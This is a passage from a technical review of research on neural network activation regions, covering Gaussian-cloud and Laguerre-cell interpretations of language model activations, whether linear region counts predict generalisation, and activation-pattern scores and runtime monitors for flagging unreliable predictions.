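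Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combine regions with directions. They use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model from the 1990s that describes data as a collection of Gaussian clouds, each stretched along a few directions of its own. An activation vector x from cloud k has the form

x = μ + W · z + noise

where μ is the centre of the cloud, the columns of W are its directions, and z gives the position of x along each of them. The procedure has four steps:

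1. Record many activation vectors at one layer of a language model.
2. Use K-means clustering to choose the starting centres.
3. Adjust the centres, directions, noise and relative weights of the clouds by gradient descent to make the recorded vectors as probable as possible.
4. For a new vector, calculate how likely each cloud is to have produced it. The vector then splits into a centre and an offset along that cloud's directions, usually with one cloud dominating.

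Shafran and colleagues applied this to two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 100 million activation vectors for each fit, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clouds and ten directions per cloud.

These clouds are not activation regions. The method fits them using only the positions of the activation vectors, not the weights of later layers or the states of their units. A cloud may cover many activation regions, and the network need not be linear within it. Like the polytope lens, the method assumes that the meaning of a direction depends on where it starts. It also eases the problem of combinations, since an offset can combine ten directions.

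One cloud in Llama, for instance, is centred on the word "National". Moving an activation vector towards the cloud's centre makes the model favour words such as "Association" and "Museum". Moving it further along one of the cloud's directions makes the model favour "League" and "Football", while another direction leads to "Committee" and "Congress". Broader concepts span several clouds. An AI judge found that 61 per cent of 670 clouds had the same theme as at least one of their three nearest clouds, and 20 per cent had the same theme as all three.

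Shafran and colleagues compared the clouds with existing sparse autoencoders in several ways. In one comparison, they split activation vectors into parts with each method and measured what share of the parts, weighted by size, was interpretable. The share was 96 per cent for the clouds and 29 per cent for the sparse autoencoders. However, the researchers tested the two methods differently. An AI judge checked whether each autoencoder feature's existing description fitted the text. For a cloud's offset, graduate students checked whether the nearest vectors within the cloud shared a concept that the farthest ones lacked.

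A second comparison used a benchmark of causal interventions. The goal is to find the part of an activation vector that holds a particular piece of information, such as a city's continent, and change the model's answer by changing only that part. The multiple-choice task instead targets the position of the correct option. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Principal components are the directions along which activation vectors vary most, and the last column is a method that uses labels to learn the best directions:

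| Model and task | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Gaussian clouds | Supervised directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
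| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The clouds beat the sparse autoencoders on every task, but the comparison favoured the clouds. Shafran and colleagues fitted new clouds to the benchmark's training examples and reported the best of several settings, whereas the sparse autoencoders had been trained on general text.

It is also unclear how much the division into regions helped. As a control, the researchers fitted a single cloud with the same number of directions, which means using one set of directions everywhere. It did as well as the full mixture on the three geography tasks but reached only about 35 per cent on multiple choice, which they take as evidence that harder tasks need local structure. But principal components are also the same everywhere, and on multiple choice they beat the mixture on Llama and came within three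 points of it on Gemma, so the single cloud may have had too few directions.

The steering results are better evidence that position matters. Shafran and colleagues steered a model towards a concept either by moving its activation vector part of the way to a cloud's centre or by adding a multiple of a sparse autoencoder feature's direction. They tested 250 random centres or features per layer and had GPT-4o-mini rate the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the concept. The median score was roughly twice as high with clouds as with autoencoders on Gemma, and about a third higher on Llama, except at one of the two Llama layers. Using more clouds did not consistently improve the score, and prompting the model worked better than either method.

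Moving towards a centre probably works better because the centre is an average of real activation vectors, so the vector keeps a length that is normal for the model. Adding a large multiple of a direction can push the vector outside that range, which is the problem that Black and colleagues raised about scale. But avoiding this problem requires knowing only where activation vectors usually lie, not where the region boundaries are.

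The mixture models also lose some detail. Shafran and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders always reconstructed activation vectors more accurately than the mixtures did, but in their own results the largest mixtures did better at two of the four layers.

### One region for each token

A Gaussian cloud has no exact edge, which Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, consider a weakness. They define regions using the last layer of a language model, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score of w·z + b, where z is the final activation vector and w and b are the token's weights and bias. Each concept is a region containing all the vectors for which one token scores highest.

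These sets also have a description in terms of distance. The identity

|z|² − (w·z + b) = |z − w/2|² − (b + |w|²/4)

shows that the token with the highest score is the one with the smallest value on the right. That value is the squared distance from z to a centre at w/2, minus a weight that gives some tokens a head start. Mathematicians call such a division of space a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram.

The cells of this diagram are not activation regions either, because the edge between two cells marks where two tokens have equal scores, not where a unit switches. The cells are exact, but they only describe which token the model predicts.

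Ma and Wolfinger tested whether their definition separates categories of words better than two earlier definitions based on vectors. They trained linear classifiers in four small language models to distinguish animals from plants, and events from kinds of cognition. Their definition had the lowest error in five of the eight comparisons. In Phi-2, for example, the error for animals and plants was 11.1 per cent, against 12.1 and 14.5 for the earlier definitions. The standard deviation over repeated samples was about 5 points.

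The gains may have little to do with regions. The researchers used |w/2|² minus a cell's weight to represent the cell. This quantity equals −b by their formulas, so it is zero for every cell in a model without output biases. They note that most current models have no output biases. In those models, any advantage must come from the weight vectors.

They also proposed a score for detecting hierarchy, based on the idea that the cell for "animal" should contain the cell for "dog". The cells are disjoint by definition, so one cannot literally contain another. In a model without biases, the score for token 1 containing token 2 simplifies to (w1·w2 − |w2|²)/2, which depends only on the directions and lengths of the two weight vectors. The score may still detect real hierarchies. Its accuracy on the word lists ranged from 45 to 98 per cent across the four models, compared with about 50 per cent for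 guessing.

For earlier layers, Ma and Wolfinger introduce the Geometric Lens. It takes the hidden vector at one position in the text and runs it through the remaining layers, with every attention head restricted to that position. The predicted token is the label of the vector's region. This restriction makes the remaining layers close to a piecewise linear network, apart from smooth units and normalisation.

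But a linear region doesn't always have a single label, since the predicted class can change inside it. Giving each piece one label means cutting the regions again along the edges of the output cells. The lens also works without computing any regions, so its success doesn't depend on them.

Ma and Wolfinger tested the lens mainly on misleading prompts. One describes a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asks which city the Louvre is in. The correct answer is still Paris, but the models usually answered Marseille or Lyon. Applied at layer 20 of four language models, with prompts about Paris, London and Berlin, the lens recovered the correct city in 6 to 61 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 19 per cent for the models' normal answers. It also matched or beat two other ways of reading hidden vectors in all 12 combinations of model and city. Ma and Wolfinger did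 not compare it with sparse autoencoders, and they left steering to future work.

They interpret the result as evidence that the lens reveals what the model represented at layer 20. However, the lens also stops the model from attending to the misleading city names in any later layer, which could improve the answer by itself. Blocking attention to only those names during an otherwise normal run would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

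## Does a network with fewer regions generalise better?

The number of linear regions might predict how well a network handles new data, even if single regions mean little. The reasoning is a version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. A network with many regions has a function that can change slope in many places, so it can fit chance patterns in its training data that won't recur in the test data. If two networks fit their training data equally well, the one with fewer regions should therefore have the smaller generalisation gap.

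One fact counts against this from the start. Typical networks have more regions when they have more units, yet large networks often generalise better than small ones. But the hypothesis could mean any of three things, and some are easier to defend than others:

- Among otherwise similar networks, a higher count goes with a larger gap.
- The count ranks networks correctly even when their architectures differ.
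- Changing the count changes the gap.

### A thousand pieces that hardly matter

The function y = x has one linear region between 0 and 1. Suppose a network adds a zigzag to it, made of 1,000 straight pieces that are each 0.001 wide and alternately rise and fall by 0.00001. The sum has 1,000 regions, with slopes that alternate between 1.01 and 0.99, but it stays within 0.00001 of x.

The function ReLU(2x − 1) also goes from 0 to 1 over this interval, but has only two regions. It stays at 0 until x = 0.5, where it is 0.5 below the straight line, and then climbs twice as steeply as the line. By region count, the zigzag is 500 times as complex as this function, even though the zigzag's output barely differs from the straight line.

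In a trained network, crossing a unit's boundary also raises the count by one, whether the local linear map changes a lot or hardly at all.

### Pairs of networks that differ in one setting

Novak, Bahri and colleagues ran the largest test of the hypothesis in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018). In their main experiment, they trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They varied the width from 1 to 65,536 units and the depth from 2 to 65 layers, along with the type of unit, the initial weights and the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. For most comparisons they kept only networks that classified every training image correctly, so any difference in the gap between these networks is a difference in test accuracy.

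They measured two things around each test image. One is the Jacobian norm, which describes how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in the input. The softmax function turns the network's scores into class probabilities, and the Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each probability with respect to each pixel. Its norm is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. If every pixel receives independent random noise with a small variance ε, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about ε times the squared norm.

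The other measurement counts transitions, which are changes in any unit's state along a path. Novak and colleagues shifted an image sideways in steps until it returned to its starting position, then joined the shifted copies into a closed path, which kept the path near realistic images. They counted transitions by comparing the activation patterns of closely spaced points along it.

Both measures were much lower near training data than elsewhere. In a 20-layer MNIST network, they dropped sharply where a curve through three training digits came close to one of them, but stayed level along random curves. A count over the whole input space would therefore mostly describe places where no data falls.

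To connect the measures with generalisation, the researchers paired networks that shared every setting but one. Each pair differed in one of four ways:

| Smaller gap | Larger gap | Jacobian norm lower with the smaller gap? | Fewer transitions with the smaller gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Random labels | Yes | Yes |
| Shifted and mirrored training images added | Original images only | Yes | Yes |
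| ReLU units | HardSigmoid units | Yes | Yes |
| Small batch of images per update | All images in every update | Yes | No |

The answers describe the general trend over many pairs. The comparison of unit types is slightly biased against HardSigmoid, which is flat at both ends and rises in between. It has two thresholds, while a ReLU has only one, so it can produce extra transitions for reasons unrelated to generalisation.

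Random labels give the clearest contrast. A large enough network can memorise them, but they contain no information about the test images, so its test accuracy is no better than guessing. The networks that had memorised random labels had more transitions than matching networks trained on true labels. So for fully connected networks, the number of transitions tends to rise with the generalisation gap when little else changes. But the difference in generalisation between these networks is very large, and a measure that detects it may still miss the difference between a good network and a slightly better one.

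### Comparing networks of different sizes

The number of transitions was a poor guide to generalisation when Novak and colleagues let the architecture vary. They plotted the Jacobian norm and the number of transitions against the generalisation gap for 2,160 networks that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly and 2,097 that fitted at least 99.9 per cent of CIFAR-100. The norm rose with the gap on both datasets, but the number of transitions generally did not, because it depended so strongly on the number of units. The best network on CIFAR-10 had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data, so anyone choosing networks for their low transition counts would have avoided it.

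Dividing the count by the number of units would not fix this, because the count also depends on how the units are arranged. Wang found in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks* that random shallow networks tend to have more regions than deep ones with the same number of units. We would need to know what count to expect from each architecture before treating a high count as a warning of poor generalisation.

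The Jacobian norm's success is only partly evidence about the regions, because the norm of the probabilities' derivatives also depends on how confident the network is. Inside a region, the derivatives of the raw scores are the coefficients of the local linear map. The derivative of the correct class's probability p contains an additional factor of roughly p(1 − p), as Novak and colleagues derive under simplifying assumptions. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same map can give a norm about 25 times smaller when the network is confident.

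They also report that the derivatives of the raw scores predicted test performance less well, so some of the predictive power must come from confidence rather than the steepness of the function in each region. But confidence can mislead. Some misclassified test images had derivative norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones, although most images with the very largest norms were misclassified.

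### Measuring how far the function bends

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, looked for a measure that would be small for the zigzag and large for the bend. They took the segment between two inputs and drew a straight line between the network's outputs at its ends. The absolute deviation is the area between this line and the network's output along the segment. It is 0.000005 for the zigzag and 0.25 for ReLU(2x − 1), which is 50,000 times larger, even though the zigzag has more linear regions.

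Gamba and colleagues compared this measure with region density, the number of regions that a path crosses, in two convolutional image classifiers, VGG8 and ResNet18. Each path joined eight copies of a training image, shifted by up to a few pixels around a small circle. They stepped from one boundary to the next instead of checking evenly spaced points, so they missed only extremely short regions. They measured 1,024 such paths in every network and repeated each training run three times.

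Some of the networks had to fit noisy labels, meaning that the researchers had corrupted a share of the training labels. Fitting these labels requires a more irregular function. Others trained with data augmentation, the addition of altered copies of the training images, which should make the function smoother. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 paths on which each measure was higher for the network that should have been more irregular:

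| More irregular / less irregular | VGG8, deviation | VGG8, density | ResNet18, deviation | ResNet18, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% noisy labels / clean labels | 100 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| 60% noisy labels / clean labels | 100 | 0 | 100 | 86 |
| 100% noisy labels / clean labels | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| No augmentation / augmentation | 98 | 66 | 100 | 3 |

In VGG8, almost every path crossed fewer regions in the networks that had memorised noisy labels than in the network trained on clean labels. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts and of what Novak and colleagues found in fully connected networks. ResNet18 followed the prediction for noisy labels but strongly contradicted it for augmentation. So even the most modest claim, that region counts rise with the generalisation gap among similar networks, holds only for some architectures and settings.

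Density and deviation were only weakly correlated, even within a single network. Across paths, their rank correlation ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, where 1 would mean that the function always bent more along paths that crossed more regions. When Gamba and colleagues pooled all their networks, those with the same density had very different test errors, and deviation predicted test error better.

Deviation is also flawed, because multiplying the output layer's weights and biases by ten multiplies the deviation by ten without moving any unit's boundary or changing any classification. The same change usually shrinks the Jacobian norm, because it makes the network more confident. Two networks that classify every image identically can therefore have very different values on either measure, and the two measures can give opposite answers about which network is simpler.

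The result for augmentation is also partly due to the choice of paths. The paths consist of shifted copies of images, and augmentation commonly includes shifting images by a few pixels, which teaches a network to give such copies the same label. Gamba and colleagues use deviation to show what counting regions misses, and the noisy-label results are convincing for that purpose. They don't propose deviation as a new measure of generalisation.

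### Double descent

The strongest evidence against counting regions comes from networks that are larger than necessary to fit all their training data. As neural networks get larger, test error often falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit every training example, and then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. The traditional account predicts only the first fall and the rise. Error falls because a larger model can capture more of the real pattern, then rises because the model starts to fit accidents of the training data.

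Gamba and colleagues reproduced it with ResNet18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, with 20 per cent of the training labels noisy and no regularisation or augmentation. The width here is the number of channels in the network's first block, and the standard ResNet18 has 64. The results fell into three ranges:

| Width | Training error | Test error | Absolute deviation | Region density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
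| Up to 4 | Above 30% | Falls | Low | Rises |
| 4 to 16 | Falls to zero | Rises to its peak | Rises to its peak | Rises |
| 16 to 64 | Zero | Falls | Falls | Rises |

From width 16, every network fits every noisy label, so training error no longer distinguishes them. The wider ones cross more regions but still do better on the test images. Deviation falls along with test error, so the network's functions on neighbouring regions become more similar. The zigzag is an extreme case, with many boundaries and hardly any change at each one.

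The narrowest networks had low deviation because they hadn't fitted the data, so a low value suggests good generalisation only if a network has learned its training set. Density wrongly predicts which networks generalise better when they have identical training error and the same general design, which is the fairest comparison.

It is less clear why wider networks settle on smoother functions. Novak and colleagues conjecture that a small network has so few ways to fit the data that training pushes its weights to extreme values, whereas a large one has many solutions, including smooth ones. That would explain the peak at the threshold, where the network can only just fit the noise. They say the idea still needs testing. Gamba and colleagues' experiment is consistent with the idea, but it covers one architecture and one dataset and doesn't show that the smoother function causes the lower error.

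### Fewer regions when learning fails

A low count can also mean that a network has learned very little. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, trained a small network on random points in a square with random labels, and counted every region inside the square exactly. The network had three layers of 32 units. They made the task harder by adding points, which leaves the architecture and the theoretical maximum number of regions unchanged. The counts are averages over five runs:

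| Training points | Before training | After 10,000 passes | After 50,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 68 | 41 |

The number of regions rose when the dataset grew from 200 to 500 points, as expected if the network forms more regions to memorise more labels. The number fell beyond 500 points and almost collapsed at 10,000. Qi and colleagues call this reduced use of regions expressivity saturation.

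The network was failing on the hardest cases in the table. It has only about 2,300 weights and biases, far too few to memorise 10,000 unrelated labels, and the plots show that it never formed a useful decision boundary. The most plausible explanation is that the network used more regions as long as it could make progress, and moved towards a nearly flat function when it couldn't.

The collapse was less complete in other settings. With three-dimensional inputs and the same architecture, the count fell from 12,657 before training to 12,209 after 100 passes for 10,000 points, and to 6,163 for 100,000 points. However, those runs were much shorter.

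These experiments give no direct evidence about test accuracy, since no network can beat guessing on new points with random labels. But they show a weakness in judging a network by its generalisation gap alone. A network that outputs the same class for every input can have a single region and almost no gap, because it does equally badly on the training and test data. A rule that rewards few regions and a small gap would give this network a top score. It therefore matters that Novak and colleagues compared only networks that had fitted their training data.

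After 100 training passes, the same architecture had more regions on two tasks with a real pattern than on randomly labelled points. It went from 1,151 regions to 1,725 on 1,000 points arranged in two interlocking crescents, and from 1,154 to 2,505 on a task with five classes in concentric rings. On 1,000 randomly labelled points, it had only 1,288 regions after 100 passes, though this later rose to 3,152. Whether memorisation appears to need more regions than learning can therefore depend on how long the network has trained when the regions are counted.

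### Changing the regions on purpose

The number of regions can easily change without changing the generalisation gap. For example, adding 1,000 units to the last hidden layer of any trained network, each with an outgoing weight of zero, creates many more activation regions but leaves the network's output the same for every input. If the outgoing weights are tiny instead of zero, the new units also create new linear regions, but they change the output too little to affect test accuracy. So the number of regions can't by itself be what makes a network generalise well or badly. At most, training methods that change the regions might usually change generalisation too.

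A link between fewer regions and better generalisation looks doubtful, because the choice of optimiser can also change the regions. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) examined the local geometry of the regions in small trained networks. According to Qi and colleagues' summary, it found that different optimisation techniques could produce very different regions at similar test accuracy. In Qi and colleagues' own experiment with 5,000 randomly labelled points, switching the optimiser from Adam to plain stochastic gradient descent raised the number of regions from 452 to 962, although neither network could have generalised from random labels.

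Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, tried to create regions near the data during training. Their method adds a penalty on each unit's pre-activation, which is its total before the ReLU. If the gradient of the pre-activation stays the same, a value closer to zero means the unit's boundary is closer to the example. The penalty on a layer is the length of its vector of pre-activations divided by the number of units, averaged over a batch of examples. Earlier layers count more, and in most runs the penalty fades to zero by the end of training.

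The penalty doesn't have to move any boundaries. In the three-unit network described at the start, halving the weights and bias of h1 halves its total everywhere without moving its boundary. Wei and colleagues therefore measured the distances directly in one of their small networks and found that boundaries were indeed closer to the data than after ordinary training.

They tested the method on small two-dimensional datasets where they could count every region. They used a plain network with five layers of 32 units and a network with residual connections, each with and without batch normalisation. The penalty increased the number of regions in all four cases. Networks trained with it also learned faster and had higher test accuracy over most of training, so in these experiments more regions went with better generalisation.

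The results on the main dataset, which Wei and colleagues describe as 500 random points assigned to two classes, are hard to interpret. If the class doesn't depend on position, no network can do better than guessing on new points, and any gain in test accuracy would be luck. The results on the crescents and concentric rings are easier to trust because both datasets have a pattern to learn. On the crescents, the penalised networks were more accurate in the early passes, and the results on the rings were similar.

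Wei and colleagues then applied the penalty to four ImageNet classifiers: VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Early in training, all four were more accurate on held-out images than without the penalty. By the end, their accuracy was about the same as without it, or slightly higher in several cases. Wei and colleagues didn't count regions in these networks, so we can't tell whether the early gain came with more regions.

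Regions may not be the reason for the improvement, since the transformer has no linear regions and its accuracy followed the same course as that of the other networks. Wei and colleagues don't attribute the transformer's improvement to regions. Keeping the totals small also changes other things, including the scale of the signals passing through the network, and any of these could speed up early training.

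The experiment therefore varies the penalty, which changes the regions along with everything else the penalty affects. To isolate the effect of the regions, someone would need to move boundaries closer to the data while holding the size of the signals constant, then measure test accuracy in the same networks. Wei and colleagues also trained networks with the penalty at full strength throughout, and these finished with lower accuracy on ImageNet than networks whose penalty faded. Constant pressure to keep boundaries near the data doesn't seem to help in the end, but the penalty also limits how strongly units can respond to an image, which could lower accuracy wherever the boundaries lie.

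## Can the training examples near a region show which predictions to trust?

A region count describes a whole network, but someone using the network often needs to know whether to trust its prediction for one input. *Predicting Unreliable Predictions by Shattering a Neural Network* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging this by the activation region the input falls in. It treats each region as a small separate model, with its own training examples and its own error rate on them. If a region holds many training examples and the network classifies nearly all of them correctly, its prediction for a new input there should be reliable. Predictions in a region with few examples or many errors deserve less trust.

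### Too few examples in each region

Hoeffding's inequality is a standard way to get from an observed error rate to a limit on the true one. If a region holds m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error rate lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

of the observed rate. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05. With 1,000 examples the margin is 0.043. With one example it is 1.36, which is useless because an error rate always lies between 0 and 1. Bringing the margin down to 0.1 takes 185 examples, but in the image classifiers that He and colleagues tested, most regions held at most one. With no examples the margin is infinite, and Ji and colleagues point out that test inputs to deep networks overwhelmingly fall in regions with no training examples.

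Even with more training examples per region, Hoeffding's inequality would not apply, because it assumes that the examples had no influence on the function or the regions, and training used them to shape both. For example, a network that has memorised random labels for ten classes has zero training error everywhere, so a region with 1,000 examples would get an upper limit of 4.3 per cent on its error rate. The true rate on new examples with random labels would be 90 per cent. Examples not used in training would remove this bias, but they would be spread just as thinly over the regions.

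### Borrowing evidence from similar patterns

Ji and colleagues address the shortage by letting each region use evidence from others. Regions with similar activation patterns share most of their active units, and therefore most of their weights, so the network's errors in one should be informative about the other. The weight k(i, j) measures how relevant region j is to region i. It is largest when the two patterns are identical and falls along a bell curve as the Hamming distance between them grows. The density of training examples around region i is then

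density(i) = Σⱼ mⱼ · k(i, j) / Σₗ Σⱼ mⱼ · k(l, j)

where mⱼ is the number of training examples in region j. The denominator makes the densities of all regions add up to one. The errors get the same treatment:

error(i) = (1/N) · Σₗ [k(l, i) · eₗ / Σⱼ density(j) · k(l, j)]

Here N is the total number of training examples and eₗ is the number that the network misclassifies in region l. Each mistake raises the error of every region with a similar pattern, and the inner sum keeps the density-weighted average equal to the network's overall training error. The unreliability score of a region is

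error(i) + (1/density(i)) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

which is finite even for an empty region.

The three-unit network from the start shows how an empty region gets a score. Suppose it has five training examples, two with pattern 1 1 1, two with 1 0 1 and one with 0 0 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let an example's weight halve with each unit that differs, instead of following a bell curve. Region 1 1 0 has no examples, but its weighted count is 2 · ½ + 2 · ¼ + 1 · ¼ = 1.75. The count for 1 1 1 is 3.125, so a prediction there has more support.

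Ji and colleagues could not list the patterns that occur in a large network, so they summed over every conceivable one. In this example, that would include the impossible pattern 0 0 1, with a count of 2. Including impossible patterns makes the densities of the real regions too low. They also used only the last ReLU layer, so their "regions" are groups of activation regions with the same last-layer pattern.

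The score is far too loose to use as a limit on the error rate, though it has the form of one. Its second term, averaged over regions in proportion to their density, equals C · √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)), where C is the number of regions and N is the number of training examples. With the 42,500 training images in the CIFAR experiments and δ = 0.05, this average exceeds 1 once there are more than about 150 regions. The proof also assumes that the network doesn't depend on the examples, and the limit applies to the expected smoothed error, which includes mistakes from other regions.

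Ji and colleagues inferred from the average that networks with fewer regions generalise better, all else being equal. Comparing two error limits that are both above 1 can't establish this, and in the double-descent experiments the wider networks crossed more regions but had lower test error. For single predictions, Ji and colleagues assume that a higher limit means a higher error. They call this assumption "a leap of faith" and rely on experiments to justify it.

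If a network classifies all its training images correctly, the error term is zero in every region and the ranking depends only on density, meaning how many training examples have similar patterns. The title of the revised paper, *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (2022), describes this more accurately than the original title.

### How well the score ranks predictions

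Ji and colleagues tested the score against eight other methods on two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50. One task was to pick out test images that the network had misclassified, and the other was to pick out images from a different collection, such as SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The table gives the AUC, here the chance that a method rates a random misclassified or foreign image as less reliable than a random ordinary one. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. Cluster distance uses real-valued activations instead of on/off states.

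| Trained on, task | Network | Pattern score | Entropy | Highest class probability | Cluster distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, own errors | VGG16 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.898 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10, own errors | ResNet50 | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.895 | 0.867 |
| CIFAR-100, own errors | VGG16 | 0.864 | 0.856 | 0.853 | 0.722 |
| CIFAR-100, own errors | ResNet50 | 0.827 | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images | VGG16 | 0.738 | 0.725 | 0.719 | 0.639 |
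| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images | ResNet50 | 0.750 | 0.745 | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN images | VGG16 | 0.797 | 0.786 | 0.776 | 0.561 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN images | ResNet50 | 0.807 | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.810 |

The pattern score beats entropy in four of the eight comparisons and loses in the other four. Entropy takes one line of code and needs no training data, whereas the pattern score needs the patterns of all the training images and 7,500 labelled validation images to tune δ and the width of the bell curve. The main advantage of the pattern score is that it doesn't need class probabilities, so it would also work for a network that predicts a quantity such as a price.

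The pattern score does better than cluster distance in six comparisons, but the large gaps are all on VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-100. On ResNet50, the two methods are within 0.004 of each other in three of the four comparisons.

On CIFAR-100, rejecting the least reliable predictions raised accuracy on the rest from 70–73 per cent to 90–92 per cent, averaged over all possible thresholds. That average includes very strict thresholds, at which hardly any predictions are kept. Ji and colleagues report the same range when entropy is used to decide which predictions to reject.

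The pattern score differed most clearly from entropy in which unfamiliar images it rated as reliable. When a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 processed images from CIFAR-100, the score tended to be higher for classes that resembled the training classes, mostly mammals and vehicles. Its correlation with the novelty of the class was 0.51, compared with 0.25 for entropy and 0.35 for cluster distance. The score is a sensible measure of familiarity, but it is less helpful for catching errors, because the network has no correct label for a kind of animal it was never trained on.

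### Warning when a pattern is new

A simpler approach asks only whether the network has produced a similar pattern before. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) built a monitor of this kind with self-driving cars in mind:

1. After training, run the training images through the network again and record the patterns of one layer near the output. Keep a separate list for each class, and include only images that the network classifies correctly.
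2. Add every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance of a recorded one.
3. When a new image arrives, look up its pattern in the list for the predicted class, and give a warning if it is missing.

The lists are long because a single pattern of 40 units has 820 others within distance 2. Cheng and colleagues stored them as binary decision diagrams, a compact format for sets of binary strings in which a lookup takes time proportional to the number of units. The format can handle about 200 units in practice, so for larger layers they monitored only the units with the most influence on the class.

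On MNIST they monitored a layer of 40 units in a network that misclassified 1.19 per cent of the validation images. The first two columns of results are theirs, and the last two follow from these rates:

| Allowed distance | Images with a warning | Warnings that were errors | Errors detected | False alarms on correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% | 1.6% |
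| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% | 0.4% |

At distance 2, a prediction with a warning is about 27 times as likely to be wrong as an average one, but the monitor misses 84 per cent of the errors. Most misclassified digits evidently have patterns close to those of correctly classified digits. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that a warning always means the pattern is unlike any recorded for that class, but two thirds of the predictions with warnings were still correct. They didn't test whether low class probabilities would have flagged the same images.

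They tried the same method on German traffic signs, monitoring only the stop sign. At distance 3, the monitor gave warnings for 4.58 per cent of images, and 54.5 per cent of those images were misclassified, a much higher share than on MNIST. But this could be as few as 6 errors in 11 warnings, because the smallest set that fits the published percentages has 240 images. They give an error rate only for all 43 kinds of sign together, so we can't calculate what share of stop-sign errors the monitor detected. At distance 3 the share was at most three quarters, since the monitor caught a third more errors at distance 0.

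### Confidence far from the data

Class probabilities also have a weakness that comes from the shape of the regions. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that a ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident along almost every straight path away from the origin. A network has finitely many activation regions and each one is convex, so a straight path can't return to a region after leaving it and must eventually enter an unbounded region that it never leaves. There, every class score is a linear function, and the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, so the softmax function gives the top class a probability that approaches 1.

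In the three-unit network, suppose the output is the score for class A and class B always scores 1. At (2, 0.5) the output is 2, and the probability of A is 0.73. Doubling the input to (4, 1) raises the output to 6 and the probability to 0.993. At five times the original input, the output is 18 and the probability is 0.99999996, although there is no new evidence for class A at either larger input.

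The theorem requires the map of each region to have no two identical rows, meaning that no two class scores respond to the input in exactly the same way. Going left from the origin breaks this condition because all three units stay off, so both scores are constant and the probability of B stays at 0.73 however far the input moves. Hein and colleagues consider such cases very unlikely in a normally trained network. They acknowledge a more serious limitation, which is that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixels have a smallest and a largest value and an image therefore can't move infinitely far away.

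Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to make a network less confident, but it only delays the effect. Hein and colleagues instead trained networks to give low confidence on images of noise. They report that this also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs, with test errors similar to those of standard training. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which compute scores from distances to the training examples and give the classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

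Activation patterns don't solve the problem, because the pattern stops changing once the path enters its last region. The inputs (2, 0.5) and (2000, 500) have the same pattern, 1 1 1, so Ji and colleagues' score is the same for both, and a pattern monitor that accepts the first will also accept the second. The units' real-valued outputs do differ, with h1 outputting 1.5 at the first input and 2,499 at the second.

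### Patterns against real-valued activations

A monitor can record the lowest and highest value that each unit reaches on the training data, instead of whether the unit is on or off, as *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. A convolutional network applies each channel at many positions in an image, so for each channel in some of the later layers, they record the share of positions where it is on and its lowest and highest total. They also record the real-valued outputs of the layer just before the class scores. They then group the training images of each class by their shares and note the range of every measurement within each group. A new image's score is the number of its measurements that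 fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting group in its predicted class.

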